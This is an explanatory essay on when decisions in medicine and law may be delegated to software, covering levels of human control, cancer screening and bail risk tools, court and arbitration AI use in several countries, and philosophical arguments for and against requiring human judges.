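# Delegating decisions to machines in medicine and law: when a human must be involved

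## What does it mean to delegate a decision to a machine?

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting software do work that a person would otherwise do in deciding someone's case. Hospitals do this when they use a program to check X-rays for signs of cancer, and courts do it when they use one to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The moral question is which decisions a human must make, or at least control, even where the software would decide as well or better. One answer is that decisions restricting a person's liberty, such as criminal sentences, need a human more than medical decisions such as diagnoses do. The opposing answer is that the decision should go to whichever decides better, human or machine, in both law and medicine. In practice, a decision has several parts, and most systems now in use take over only some of them.

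### The steps of a decision

Suppose a judge must decide whether a defendant goes home before his trial or waits in jail. She gathers facts: the charge, his record and whether he has an address. She predicts whether he would come back to court, and weighs the risk that he wouldn't against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted of the charge. She chooses between release, release on conditions and detention, and gives reasons. If the defendant disputes the result, somebody, usually a higher court, hears his challenge. The defendant, like the patient in a hospital, is the decision-subject, the person the decision concerns.

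A machine can do any one of these things while people do the others. Speech-recognition software can simply record the testimony, and a risk score is only a prediction. A machine could also do some of the weighing and choosing. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, cites a group of French academics for the view that setting damages in a personal injury claim is largely mechanical once a machine has access to the recent rulings. A human judge could then decide who was at fault and leave the sum to a program. A judge can also decide a case and have a language model write the judgment. Vos imagines a government that sets pensions by AI, where anyone who disputes the amount can go to a human court. Software can also help handle challenges to human decisions. At Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, a program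 called Victor does the preliminary examination of appeals in 5 seconds, where staff took 44 minutes, according to court figures in *Los jueces y la IA*, a column in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder.

The journalist Luiz Queiroz (2026, in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*) describes a manual from the state judges' school in Rio de Janeiro that sets out which steps of a decision AI may help with. AI may summarise the file, organise each side's arguments, list the evidence, search the case law, and help to draft and revise the decision. The judge must still interpret the law, assess the evidence and choose the result. Queiroz raises the worry that whoever selects and orders the material influences how the judge sees it. To address this, the manual requires judges to keep the original sources, look for contradictory information and check the results. That lowers the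 risk, but a judge who reads a summary because she has no time for the file will struggle to notice what the summary left out.

### Degrees of delegation

*On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships* (McCoy, Burkell and colleagues, 2019) calls the common phrase "a human in the loop" ambiguous. It is, because it covers arrangements with very little in common. Five of them are worth distinguishing, and the quickest way is to ask what happens in each if the human does nothing.

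| Degree | What the machine does | What the human does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Supplies a fact, a score or a draft | Weighs it with everything else, then decides | There is no decision |
| Human approval of each case | Proposes a complete decision | Accepts, changes or rejects it | There is no decision |
| Human supervision with a veto | Decides | Watches, and can step in | The machine's decision takes effect |
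| Human review on request | Decides | Reconsiders a case if the decision-subject asks | The machine's decision stands |
| Full automation | Decides | Nothing in the individual case | The machine's decision stands |

The decisions in the last three rows are all automated, meaning they take effect without a human deciding the individual case. Airline pilots who oversee an autopilot have a veto. Networking equipment runs with full automation, and McCoy and colleagues give it as a case where hardly anyone sees a need for human control. Utah is testing automated renewal of some medical prescriptions.

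Support and approval are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. A judge who signs a finished draft with forty more waiting has approved a proposal, whatever the rules call it. The label describes what the human has authority to do, but not how much she actually does, which is hard for outsiders to observe.

### A scan and a bail hearing

Two cases will serve as the standard examples of delegation in medicine and in law.

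In the first case, a woman has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A learning algorithm has built a program from many earlier images, each labelled by whether the patient had cancer. The program computes a score for the new image and flags it if the score is above a cut-off, perhaps marking the suspicious area. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) distinguishes the program's output, which assigns the image to the class "malignant tumour", from a doctor's decision about whether the patient needs further tests. The radiologist therefore makes the decision, using the flag as decision support.

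The program can be wrong in two ways. If it flags a healthy woman and the radiologist agrees, she comes back, worried, for more images and possibly a biopsy, a laboratory test of a tissue sample. The biopsy normally shows that she does not have cancer. If the program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the error is discovered when symptoms appear or at a later screening, so treatment starts late.

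The cut-off determines the balance between these errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 women have a scan and 10 of them have cancer. At a high cut-off, the program flags 8 of the 10 cancers and 40 of the 990 healthy women. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, is 8/10, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly passes, is 950/990, or about 96%. At a lower cut-off, it might flag 9 of the cancers and 120 of the healthy women, which raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers specificity to 870/990, or about 88%. The lower cut-off finds one more cancer but produces 80 more false alarms. Deciding whether that is better is the weighing step, which facts about breast tissue can't settle. Somebody has to do it for all patients at once, before the system goes into use. Even full automation therefore contains a human judgment about competing harms, made by people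 who never saw the patient.

The second case is the bail hearing. A court officer enters details such as the defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates into a risk assessment tool, which estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend or miss court. The tool produces a number or a category such as "high risk". The judge reads it with the rest of the file, hears the lawyers and decides. Scantamburlo and colleagues report that courts and correctional agencies in the United States and Britain already use such tools for bail, custody, sentencing and parole. At a sentencing hearing, the judge receives the score after the conviction. The score bears on how dangerous the person may be in future, which is only one of the things a sentence depends on.

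Here too, a person makes the decision, in this case the judge, and the program uses a score and a cut-off between categories. But the court usually finds out about only one kind of error. If the tool rates a dangerous man as low risk and the judge releases him, he may commit a crime, which reveals the mistake. If it rates a harmless man as high risk and the judge detains him, nobody learns of the mistake, because a man in jail has no chance to show that he would have turned up for his trial. The court has no equivalent of the biopsy that shows a hospital which women it recalled in error.

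Scantamburlo and colleagues caution that error rates from testing are a guide to future cases only if the new people come from the same population as the people tested. Their example is a pregnancy test tried out on teenagers and then sold to the middle-aged. The same caution applies to both programs.

Both programs could be used to make decisions as well as to support them. A hospital could let the software clear all low-scoring scans without a radiologist looking at them, and a court system could release every defendant below a given score without a hearing. Neither change would require different code, because the rules for using the software determine how much of the decision is delegated.

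### Outcome and process, useful and required

A person subject to a decision can complain that it was wrong or complain about how it was made. The first complaint concerns outcome value, the worth of getting the decision right, such as finding a tumour in time or releasing a harmless defendant. The second concerns process value, the worth of how a decision is made, apart from whether it is correct.

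Comparing two cases with the same outcome isolates the value of the process. For example, two people might commit the same crime and both get eighteen months, which we can assume is the right sentence. A judge listens to one of them and explains the sentence in person. The other gets a letter with a number from a program. If the second person has a grievance, it must be about the process, because both got the same sentence.

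Much of the case for fair procedure is about outcomes. Hearings bring out facts missing from the file, and losers who feel that someone listened may obey the ruling more willingly. These benefits would count equally in favour of a machine that produced them. Vos's reasons for keeping human judges concern both outcomes and process. He holds that justice is as much about people's confidence in the system as about precise outcomes. Confidence is at least partly a result, and people might one day have it in machines. (He thinks younger people are already less hostile to the idea than most lawyers.) His other main reason is that a final judicial decision is a person's last chance to assert their rights, so people should give up a human judge only with informed consent and after legislation. This reason is about process, because it would hold even against a perfectly accurate machine. Scantamburlo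 and colleagues also ask for more than accuracy. On their account, a system is legitimate when people have rational grounds to trust its decision-makers and a working means of distrusting them, that is, of exposing and contesting what they do.

McCoy and colleagues sort the reasons for involving people into three classes: performance, responsibility and human moral capacities. Performance reasons apply when a human improves the results. For example, the Australian government's automated debt calculation, known as robo-debt, frequently overestimated what people with irregular incomes owed because it was not designed to allow for them. A person looking at the individual file might have caught the error. But whether a human is useful depends on the circumstances and can change. Pilots guard against autopilot failures, but they are also a frequent cause of accidents, and they lose their skills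 without practice. If human corrections come to do more harm than good, performance becomes a reason to remove the human.

A hospital that knows its radiologists catch tumours the software misses has a duty to keep them, but only for as long as they have that advantage. The dispute between medicine and law is about whether there is also a stronger duty to have a human make certain decisions *even if* the human adds nothing to accuracy or reduces it. If there is, the people subject to those decisions have what some call a right to a human decision, a claim that a human must make the decision or be able to review and change it. McCoy and colleagues believe that sentencing, bail and parole require human control in this way, while granting some evidence that algorithms predict reoffending as well as experts or better. They base this view on human empathy and moral judgment, but they assert it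 in a few sentences more than they argue for it.

Whether responsibility requires a human decision-maker depends on what responsibility means. McCoy and colleagues note that when an automated system causes harm that nobody intended or could foresee, American law may leave it unclear who is liable. A legislature could close that gap by making the manufacturer or the hospital pay, with no human deciding any case. If responsibility means paying compensation, a human decision-maker is only one convenient solution. But compensation is not enough if a particular person must be able to answer for what they did to the person harmed.

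### Courts and arbitrators in late 2026

Courts widely use machines to support decisions but, officially, have hardly begun to let machines make them. In April 2026 Vos named China, Brazil and Argentina as countries where AI already informs judges extensively. He expects machines to decide many routine cases soon, at first only where the parties agree to it.

Brazil has the best figures. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers the judiciary, counted 157 AI projects, of which 92 were finished and in regular use and 82 were built to generate text such as summaries and drafts (CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025)). Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports a later CNJ survey of 1,041 judges, in which 84% said they use AI in their work, up from 13.3% in 2024. Of those users, 67.3% have it draft documents, 62.1% never disclose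 its use in the document, and 97.1% say they always review what it produces. That review is self-reported, and about 19,000 judges share some 83 million pending cases, or roughly 4,400 each, so it may not always be thorough.

In 2019, a court in Hangzhou, China, used an AI assistant called Xiao Zhi 3.0 in a case against ten people who had not repaid bank loans, according to *Nhìn từ mô hình AI góp phần tự động hóa hệ thống*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Mới. One judge resolved the case against all ten in a single hearing of about half an hour. A court in Suzhou has used AI to help examine evidence and draft rulings in traffic disputes. In criminal cases, Chinese judges and prosecutors consult a program called Xiao Baogong, which suggests a sentence based on past rulings in similar cases. They may reject the suggestion, but it is unclear how much it influences them. Cuarto Poder reports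 that judges in Shenzhen, with the help of a language model, each resolved an average of 249 more cases in 2025 than the year before. The figure comes from the court itself, and no independent audit has examined the quality of the rulings.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Buenos Aires Province, Argentina, barred the use of AI in that province to assess evidence or form verdicts. The court ruled that the judicial function cannot be delegated, according to *В Аргентине запретили использовать ИИ в судопроизводстве* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета.

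More courts in other countries have taken up AI since the summer. Mexico's Supreme Court approved its use in justices' offices on 4 September without naming a tool or issuing guidelines, according to Cuarto Poder. Courts in more than 20 Russian regions are testing AI for legal research, error-spotting and hearing records, though the country's chief justice insists that only judges will assess evidence and decide cases (The Insider's *Суды более 20 регионов России начали пробное внедрение ИИ в свою работу*). South Africa's judiciary is still finishing a draft policy on AI. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that Ingrid Opperman, a judge there, has distinguished between AI as an assistant and AI as a decision-maker.

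Arbitration, in which the parties agree to have a neutral private individual settle their dispute, has gone a step further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR (2025)). Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) sets out the AI arbitrator's own rules, which have applied since 18 February 2026. Both sides must opt in, and there is no hearing. The AI summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. According to the National Law Review, a human arbitrator then confirms the structure for the legal analysis, and the AI drafts an award. The human reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues it. In the table, this counts as human approval of each case. Oddly, the AI picks the human arbitrator from the association's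 roster, though the parties may object.

Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, says it is questionable whether an arbitration award that no human signs is enforceable under the US Federal Arbitration Act (Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*). Even a human signature may not protect an award if the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party alleged that the human arbitrator had handed his job to AI, but a federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without reaching that question (Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*). A Canadian decision has set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how much reliance is too much, and how anyone would detect it in an award without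 glaring errors such as invented citations.

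## Why might a sentence require a human judge when a diagnosis does not require a human doctor?

In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for artificial intelligence in England and Wales, issued a position statement on the use of AI in the courts. Under the statement, AI may support judges but "must not determine the outcome of a case" (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). This rule applies however well the AI performs. A hospital would find it harder to defend rejecting a more accurate scan-reading program only because a person ought to read the scans.

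In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) compares an AI that diagnoses cancer with one that sentences criminals. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in a cancer diagnosis, so it makes little difference whether a person or a program produces it. But he thinks we would lose something important with a robot judge, even if its sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human's. He mentions reciprocity among fellow citizens, reasons that a defendant can understand, and a judge who shares in human solidarity and can answer for the decision. The comparison is brief, and he presents it as an intuition.

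### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. How someone reaches a decision can matter, apart from whether the decision is correct.
2. In diagnosing cancer, this process value is small and accuracy is nearly everything.
3. In sentencing an offender, process value is large.
4. A machine cannot supply the process value of sentencing, however good its sentences are.
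5. The process value lost is worth more than the accuracy gained.
6. So a human should do the sentencing even where a machine would do it better, while a machine may do the diagnosing.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Tasioulas illustrates it in a later chapter, *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, with the choice of a life partner. You have reason to make that choice yourself, even if a kind parent or a government data analyst would choose better. Some legal scholars dispute extending this reasoning to courts. Eugene Volokh holds that only the result matters, and Aziz Huq rejects the grounds usually offered for a right to a human decision.

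The argument rests mostly on premises 3 and 4, but they establish only that a robot judge has a drawback. Justifying a prohibition also requires premise 5, which Tasioulas does not assert. He calls the weight of these values a further question and expects the answer to vary with the kind of case. This gap is large because a program that halved the number of people in prison who shouldn't be there would be much harder to reject for the sake of process than one that made sentences slightly more uniform.

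Premise 2 concerns only diagnosis, not medicine as a whole. In the later chapter, Tasioulas takes his model of a good process from medicine, using the contrast between two doctors in Plato's *Laws*. One hurries between patients, prescribing by trial and error without explanation. The other talks with the patient, learns from him, explains the illness and treats him only with his consent. If a judge should resemble the second doctor, then process must also matter when doctors treat patients.

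The comparison still holds because a diagnosis is only one part of what a doctor does. The woman who has a mammogram either has a tumour or doesn't before anyone looks at the image. Plato's good doctor does most of his persuading later, when he and the patient must agree on a treatment. But even if there is always one correct sentence, as Tasioulas assumes for the sake of argument, somebody still has to impose it. The radiologist finds something out about the patient, while the court deliberately does something to the offender in the name of everyone else. Most of the reasons for premises 3 and 4 depend on that difference.

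### Reasons a defendant can grasp

Tasioulas's chapter is about appeal judges, but its points about reasons also apply to sentencing. Reasons let the losing side check whether the decision followed the law, and challenge it if it didn't. They show that the judge dealt with the arguments. They also give some assurance that the judge reached a lawful result by applying the law rather than by luck.

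A machine might fail to provide such reasons in four ways. Its owner may keep the program secret, its builders may not understand how it works, its explanation may make sense only to a specialist, or its explanation may be clear but of the wrong kind. Tasioulas cites a program trained to tell pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies, which turned out to rely on whether there was snow in the picture. He also cites Lex Machina, which reportedly predicts the outcome of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using features such as the names of the judges and law firms. A law firm's record of losing may help predict that its client will lose, but it doesn't justify a ruling against the client.

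The fourth failure, and the most relevant to language models, is that a system may produce a proper legal justification that had nothing to do with how it reached the result. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, mentions experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions across a range of case types. If a program could have justified eighteen months as convincingly as four years, the offender cannot learn from its written reasons why he got four years.

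Human judges can fail in the same way. A judge may decide by instinct and find the reasons afterwards, and nobody can observe her thinking to check. Tasioulas replies that people can interpret one another fairly well because they share a human nature, and that a human judge at least *might* decide for the reasons she gives.

In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal points out that juries give no reasons and that there is no way to test whether they followed the judge's directions. The public still accepts their verdicts. Stern concludes that the problem with automated decisions may be less the missing explanations than the absence of a human and moral framework. Her example does not apply directly to sentencing, since in most common-law courts the jury decides only guilt, and a judge then sets the sentence and explains it. Still, a guilty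 verdict is a serious decision, and courts do not require juries to explain it.

An old-fashioned expert system avoids all four failures. Tasioulas grants that such a system runs on rules its designers can state in ordinary language. Suppose a legislature published a scale that based a sentence on the value of the goods stolen, lengthened it for past convictions and shortened it for a guilty plea, and a program applied the scale and printed each step. A defendant could follow every step, and those steps would be the ones that produced his sentence. The demand for reasons therefore excludes opaque programs but does not require a human.

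In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that the wrong occurs earlier, when the decision is being made. In their view, decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. Roughly, they must take proper care over what to believe about a person and how those beliefs bear on the decision. A parole board that follows a score whose workings it cannot see doesn't know whether the score reflects the prisoner's conduct or his postcode, so it cannot tell whether it has considered him properly. The prisoner has a complaint even if he never asks for an explanation.

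Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, or to most kinds of explanation. One practical reason to agree is that more powerful programs tend to be harder to explain, so insisting on explanations may mean accepting more wrong decisions. A prisoner might also gain more from an independent audit of the program, or a new hearing, than from an explanation of how it works.

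The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A right to an explanation concerns what the person affected receives, whereas a duty of consideration binds the decision-maker even if that person receives nothing, so someone could agree with Karlan and Kugelberg and still object to the parole board. Their claim is also only about most cases, and prison is a plausible exception, because an offender who does not know why he got four years can hardly argue on appeal that he should have got two. But the duty of consideration, like the right to an explanation, is mainly a reason against using opaque programs. A board that had studied which facts a program used, and how much weight it gave them, might meet the duty while leaving the calculation to the program.

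### A judge who answers for the sentence

In 2023 Birss became the first judge known to have written part of a judgment with ChatGPT. He said at the time that he took full personal responsibility for the text. On Tasioulas's account a judge can do this because she can commit herself to upholding the law, to deciding cases in accordance with it, and to this particular decision. A program can do none of these things, because it cannot step back and ask whether the law deserves its support. A person who loses, and thinks the decision badly wrong, may still value the fact that someone stands behind it. Tasioulas finds some wisdom in offenders who told the psychologist Mandeep Dhami that they would rather have a human judge, even one who made more errors. (Dhami herself favours the algorithm.)

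Tasioulas accepts that the people who design, test and adopt a program can answer for it, but he objects to the kind of responsibility they have. They answer in a diffuse way to everybody the program affects, whereas a judge answers directly to the person she sentences for what she has done to him. His objection would stand even if the law always held someone responsible for what the program did.

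A human judge can be held accountable in a way a program can't, but it is not clear how much this helps the defendant. English judges don't pay damages for wrong sentences, and they don't normally defend their decisions afterwards. The defendant's remedy is an appeal, and a court could hear appeals against a program's sentences too. But a program applies cruel laws the same way it applies fair ones, whereas a human judge can refuse. If she finds a sentence monstrous, she can say so in public, look for a lawful way around it, or resign.

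Patients care about answerability too. A woman whose tumour was missed will want someone to account for it, and the software's excellent record won't satisfy her. Answerability therefore supports premise 3 but somewhat weakens premise 2. It is still a stronger reason for requiring a human in sentencing, because a court imprisons someone intentionally, whereas nobody intends to miss a tumour.

### Citizens judging citizens

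By reciprocity, Tasioulas means that citizens and officials each credit the other with the ability to understand a rule and act on it. A citizen looks to the law to decide what to do, and an official later looks to the same law to decide how to treat him. In a trial, the defendant argues that he kept to the law, and the judge shows in her reasons that she took the argument into account. A program applies rules without recognising anyone as able to understand and follow them.

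In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a liberal democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who jails a man for drink-driving could later be tried for the same offence, but a program could not. This condition, called role-reversibility, explains fairly well why a sentence might require a human judge when a diagnosis does not require a human doctor. A male radiologist will probably never have a screening mammogram, but he does a woman no wrong by reading hers. If the law exempted a judge from all punishment, however, the people he sentenced would have a grievance even if his sentences were perfect.

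Real judges may seem to meet the condition only on paper. A prosperous judge of sixty who sentences a homeless teenager for stealing food is in no realistic danger of changing places with him. A defender of the condition can fairly reply that it concerns legal standing, not probability, since the same law would apply to the judge if she stole. But the people behind a machine have the same standing, since legislators who adopted a sentencing program would face it themselves if they broke the law. The program itself is not a person, so it cannot be a ruler who has placed himself above the law.

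A defender of the argument has to claim that equals must apply the rules as well as make them. This is plausible when the rules leave the judge a choice. A judge who decides how far a violent childhood should reduce a sentence has power over the defendant, and she can ask what she would accept in his place. But if a statute fixes the penalty, the judge has no such power, and it is hard to see what the defendant loses if a program applies the penalty instead.

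### Punishment as condemnation

Quarantine and prison can both confine a person for weeks, but only the prisoner is there because others blame him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment, unlike a mere penalty such as a parking ticket, expresses condemnation. Antony Duff and his co-authors, whom Tasioulas cites, similarly see the criminal trial as a way to call an offender to account, as well as to find out who is guilty.

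On this view, a machine may be unable to punish. To condemn someone is to hold them to standards you share and to take their breach of those standards seriously, which only a member of the moral community can do. A program can print the words "this was a cruel attack", but it does not find anything cruel. It could order that a man be locked up, but the punishment would lack condemnation, which is an essential part of it.

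A judge condemns an offender on the community's behalf, and one could object that a community can also send its messages through a clerk, a form or a computer. But it can condemn a particular man for a particular attack only if someone acting for it has considered that attack. Otherwise its message resembles the birthday greeting that a company's software sends to every customer.

Vos remembers a school debate about whether people would ever accept speed cameras, in which the prevailing view was that they never would. People now accept them, and he infers that it is hard to predict what else they will come to accept. Another possible explanation is that a speeding fine carries little condemnation, so little is lost when nobody considers the individual driver. If Vos is right, acceptance could eventually spread from speeding to burglary, but if the second explanation is right, people should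 resist automation more as offences become more serious.

A court could also divide the work, with a human convicting and condemning the offender and a program setting the number of months. Where the law prescribes a fixed sentence, the judge doesn't choose the number either, and the sentence still condemns. So even if the length is part of the condemnation, because it marks how serious the crime was, the need for condemnation seems to require a human to judge the wrong but may not require one to calculate the months.

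The argument about condemnation also does not apply to bail. No court has yet convicted the defendant, so nobody is entitled to condemn him, and the judge who detains him is supposed to be managing a risk. If a bail decision needs a human too, it must be for a different reason.

### Dignity

Tasioulas considers rational autonomy an important part of human dignity. This is the capacity to step back from your impulses and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on your conclusion. He asks whether only a decision-maker with this capacity can fully respect it in others. His case for saying yes is made up of the arguments about reasons, answerability and reciprocity. On this account, dignity explains why those values matter but isn't a separate argument for a human judge.

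Another version of the dignity argument is that people should be heard in person. In *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in human judgment, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein discuss the wish to meet face to face with someone who has the discretion to treat your case as special. They regard this wish mostly as a source of resistance that reformers have to manage. They also describe how discretion can make the outcome depend on the judge. In a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The applicants whom the stricter judge turned away may well have had a human hearing, but it is hard to see how letting their future depend on random assignment respected their dignity.

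In his 2025 keynote, Vos withdrew his earlier statement that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives. He now accepts that some people may prefer a machine to decide who gets custody of a child, or even when a life should end, because it takes the emotion out of the decision. He still thinks machines' inability to show mercy counts against using them as judges. But Tasioulas notes that the law can build mercy into its rules, for example by making repentance a ground for a lighter sentence. A program could apply such a rule. Whether it could tell real repentance from a rehearsed speech is a question of accuracy, and judges may not be very good at it either.

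Tasioulas replies to complaints about actual judges that human judging can always improve, and so gives people something to hope for. That is a reason to improve the courts, but it is little help to someone whose case is heard before the courts improve.

### Democratic authority

Judges sentence people in the name of the public. Tasioulas argues that taking part in government affirms people's status as free and equal citizens. He worries that a small group of companies and officials chooses the values built into AI systems, with little democratic control. In a lecture reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, described how courts could lose control without anyone deciding that they should. They would adopt standard prompts, then standard summaries, then standard risk scores and finally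 standard outcomes. They would remain formally independent but rely on technology they couldn't inspect or challenge.

These are good reasons to distrust a secret program owned by a private company, but weaker reasons to distrust machines in general. Voters in England don't elect judges and have little control over how judges use their discretion. If Parliament debated and enacted the exact weights in a sentencing program, the public would have more say over sentences than it has now. Tasioulas himself leaves democracy out of his account of the rule of law and calls democracy's bearing on judging deeply contested.

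Stern suggests that machines might compare better with human judges where politics has already compromised the courts, but she adds that a government could influence the machine too. This might be easier than influencing judges. A government that wants harsher sentences for its opponents has to win over or replace many judges, but it may need to alter only one program. Having many separate human judges therefore offers some protection, even if no single judge is very democratic.

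### The last chance to assert a right

Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls, argues from a decision's place in the legal system. In November 2024, according to the Law Gazette, he proposed a right to human oversight of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence, but conceded that it would be hard to say which decisions those are. By May 2025 he was instead making the argument behind his later remark about a person's last chance to assert their rights. People can challenge a government's or a company's automated decision in court, but they have no further recourse after a court's final decision. Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, calls it a fundamental human right to have other humans determine final outcomes, at least for anyone who hasn't accepted another method in advance.

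The finality of a decision does not by itself justify requiring a human to make it. If nobody can correct a decision, getting it right matters even more, which favours whichever decision-maker is more accurate. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, offers two further reasons why the last word should be human. Machines may never fully reproduce human emotion, empathy and insight. Machine decisions also draw on the state of knowledge at a given moment, so if people lose the ability to check them, human thought may stop shaping the law. The second reason is a strong one for keeping human judges in the appeal courts that develop legal principles, but it has little bearing on the sentence for an ordinary burglary.

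Vos acknowledges that if a machine's decision can be appealed to a human court, many people will ask why machines shouldn't make the routine decisions in the lower courts. His argument contains no clear answer, even for sentencing, where Tasioulas thinks a machine judge seems to sacrifice something important. Vos notes that appeal courts do not intervene merely because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. If they deferred to a program in the same way, most offenders would in effect get the program's decision. A right to a human judge at the final stage therefore protects offenders only if that judge is willing to consider the case afresh.

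Vos is ready to let machines decide routine money claims if both sides agree. An AI could assess the damages for a personal injury in a couple of minutes, while a hearing might be two years away. In August 2026, in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* at the Supreme Court of New South Wales, he extended the idea to medical negligence damages and to the valuation of shares in shareholder disputes. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) reports that he also pointed to eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% without human intervention. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, also thinks courts might come to accept automated decisions in low-value civil disputes, especially where the parties agree, according to *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian news report.

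Money claims are suited to decision by machine because the parties mostly want a correct figure quickly, and setting the figure condemns nobody. A human hearing is for the parties' benefit, so they can give it up. Vos has asked whether an offender should also be able to choose a machine, but left the question open. The answer depends on who has an interest in the process. Understandable reasons and an accountable judge are mainly for the defendant's benefit, and he could perhaps waive them, as he waives a trial by pleading guilty. But the public also has an interest in condemnation and democratic authority, which he cannot waive on its behalf.

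Vos asks for consent that is both free and fully informed, but courts can't easily ensure that it is free while the wait for a human judge is so long. Suppose a man in a cell can be sentenced by a program today or by a judge in eight months. He may understand the offer perfectly and accept it only because he can't bear the wait. An injured claimant who has run out of money is in a similar position.

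Requiring a human judge may not ensure that a human makes the decision. Birss's statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Vos predicts that a judge who receives 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them because of the pressure of time and money. Sales fears that the human may gradually become a rubber stamp. If that happened, a judge would sign a defendant's sentence without weighing his arguments, and could not honestly tell him why he received it.

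## Should the decision go to whoever decides better?

If a program set sentences more accurately than judges do, keeping the judges would mean that some offenders spent time in prison that the program would have spared them. On the outcome view, that is reason enough to use the program, because decisions should go to whoever makes them better, human or not. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Christoph Winter (2022) argues that AI only has to be better than people, not perfect, to have a role in the courts, and that we may even be obliged to adopt it once it is better.

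The outcome view compares machines with people, so a list of a machine's faults doesn't refute it. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai treat human decision procedures as algorithms too and ask which kind will work better. According to the law professor Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes, returning to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate. Nobody needs a hearing before the city digs up a pipe, so on the outcome view the change was simply a loss.

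### Volokh's test for a robot judge

Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) proposes a test of whether a machine judges well enough. A program and, say, ten average human performers do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill and won. The test uses the average performer because the railway couldn't hire a whole team of workers as good as John Henry. The average must come from the right pool, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appeal judges.

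Volokh applies the same standard to medicine and law. He thinks we should use a program that diagnoses reliably enough or writes sound judgments, however it works inside. He expects a legal program to produce written opinions because bare results would not be credible. Courts could start by letting programs draft opinions for judges, then let a program decide cases if judges kept adopting its drafts. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh said it becomes hard to explain a preference for "judges who are proven to produce a worse work product".

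On questions of law, the panel would mark opinions by how persuasive they are. The program would write an argument for each possible result and adopt the most persuasive one. Volokh reasons that if an argument persuades the panellists, they have concluded that its result is correct. This is the weakest part of the test, because in the experiments Vos described, machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. Either opinion might therefore persuade a panel that read it alone. The panel would at least need to see the best case for each side, and even then it might reward skill in argument more than legal judgment.

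In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges even if their results are accurate. He argues that a program that correctly predicted a good judge's decisions would still be relying on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Volokh holds that only the output matters. Afrouzi's objection is stronger in unusual cases, where a past correlation may no longer hold, but that is a concern about accuracy, which a harder test could check.

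### Variation between judges

Matching the average judge may not be much of an achievement if judges disagree widely about the same case. In *Noise*, Kahneman and colleagues call such variation noise, as distinct from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. A review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives the example of two felons who should both get five years but instead get three and seven, so both sentences are wrong even though their average is right.

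Gaps of this size seem to occur. *Kahneman et al — Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Labaree, 2021) cites an experiment in which a random pair of judges gave sentences 3.5 years apart for a crime with an average sentence of seven years. It also links to a review that criticises Kahneman et al.'s book for relying on single studies that are hard to replicate. Retraining the harshest judges would not solve the problem. Noise comes mostly from how judges differ over particular defendants, not from how severe they are in general, according to a passage from the book that Econlib quotes. For example, one judge may be hard on drug dealers and gentle with drunk drivers, while her colleague is the reverse.

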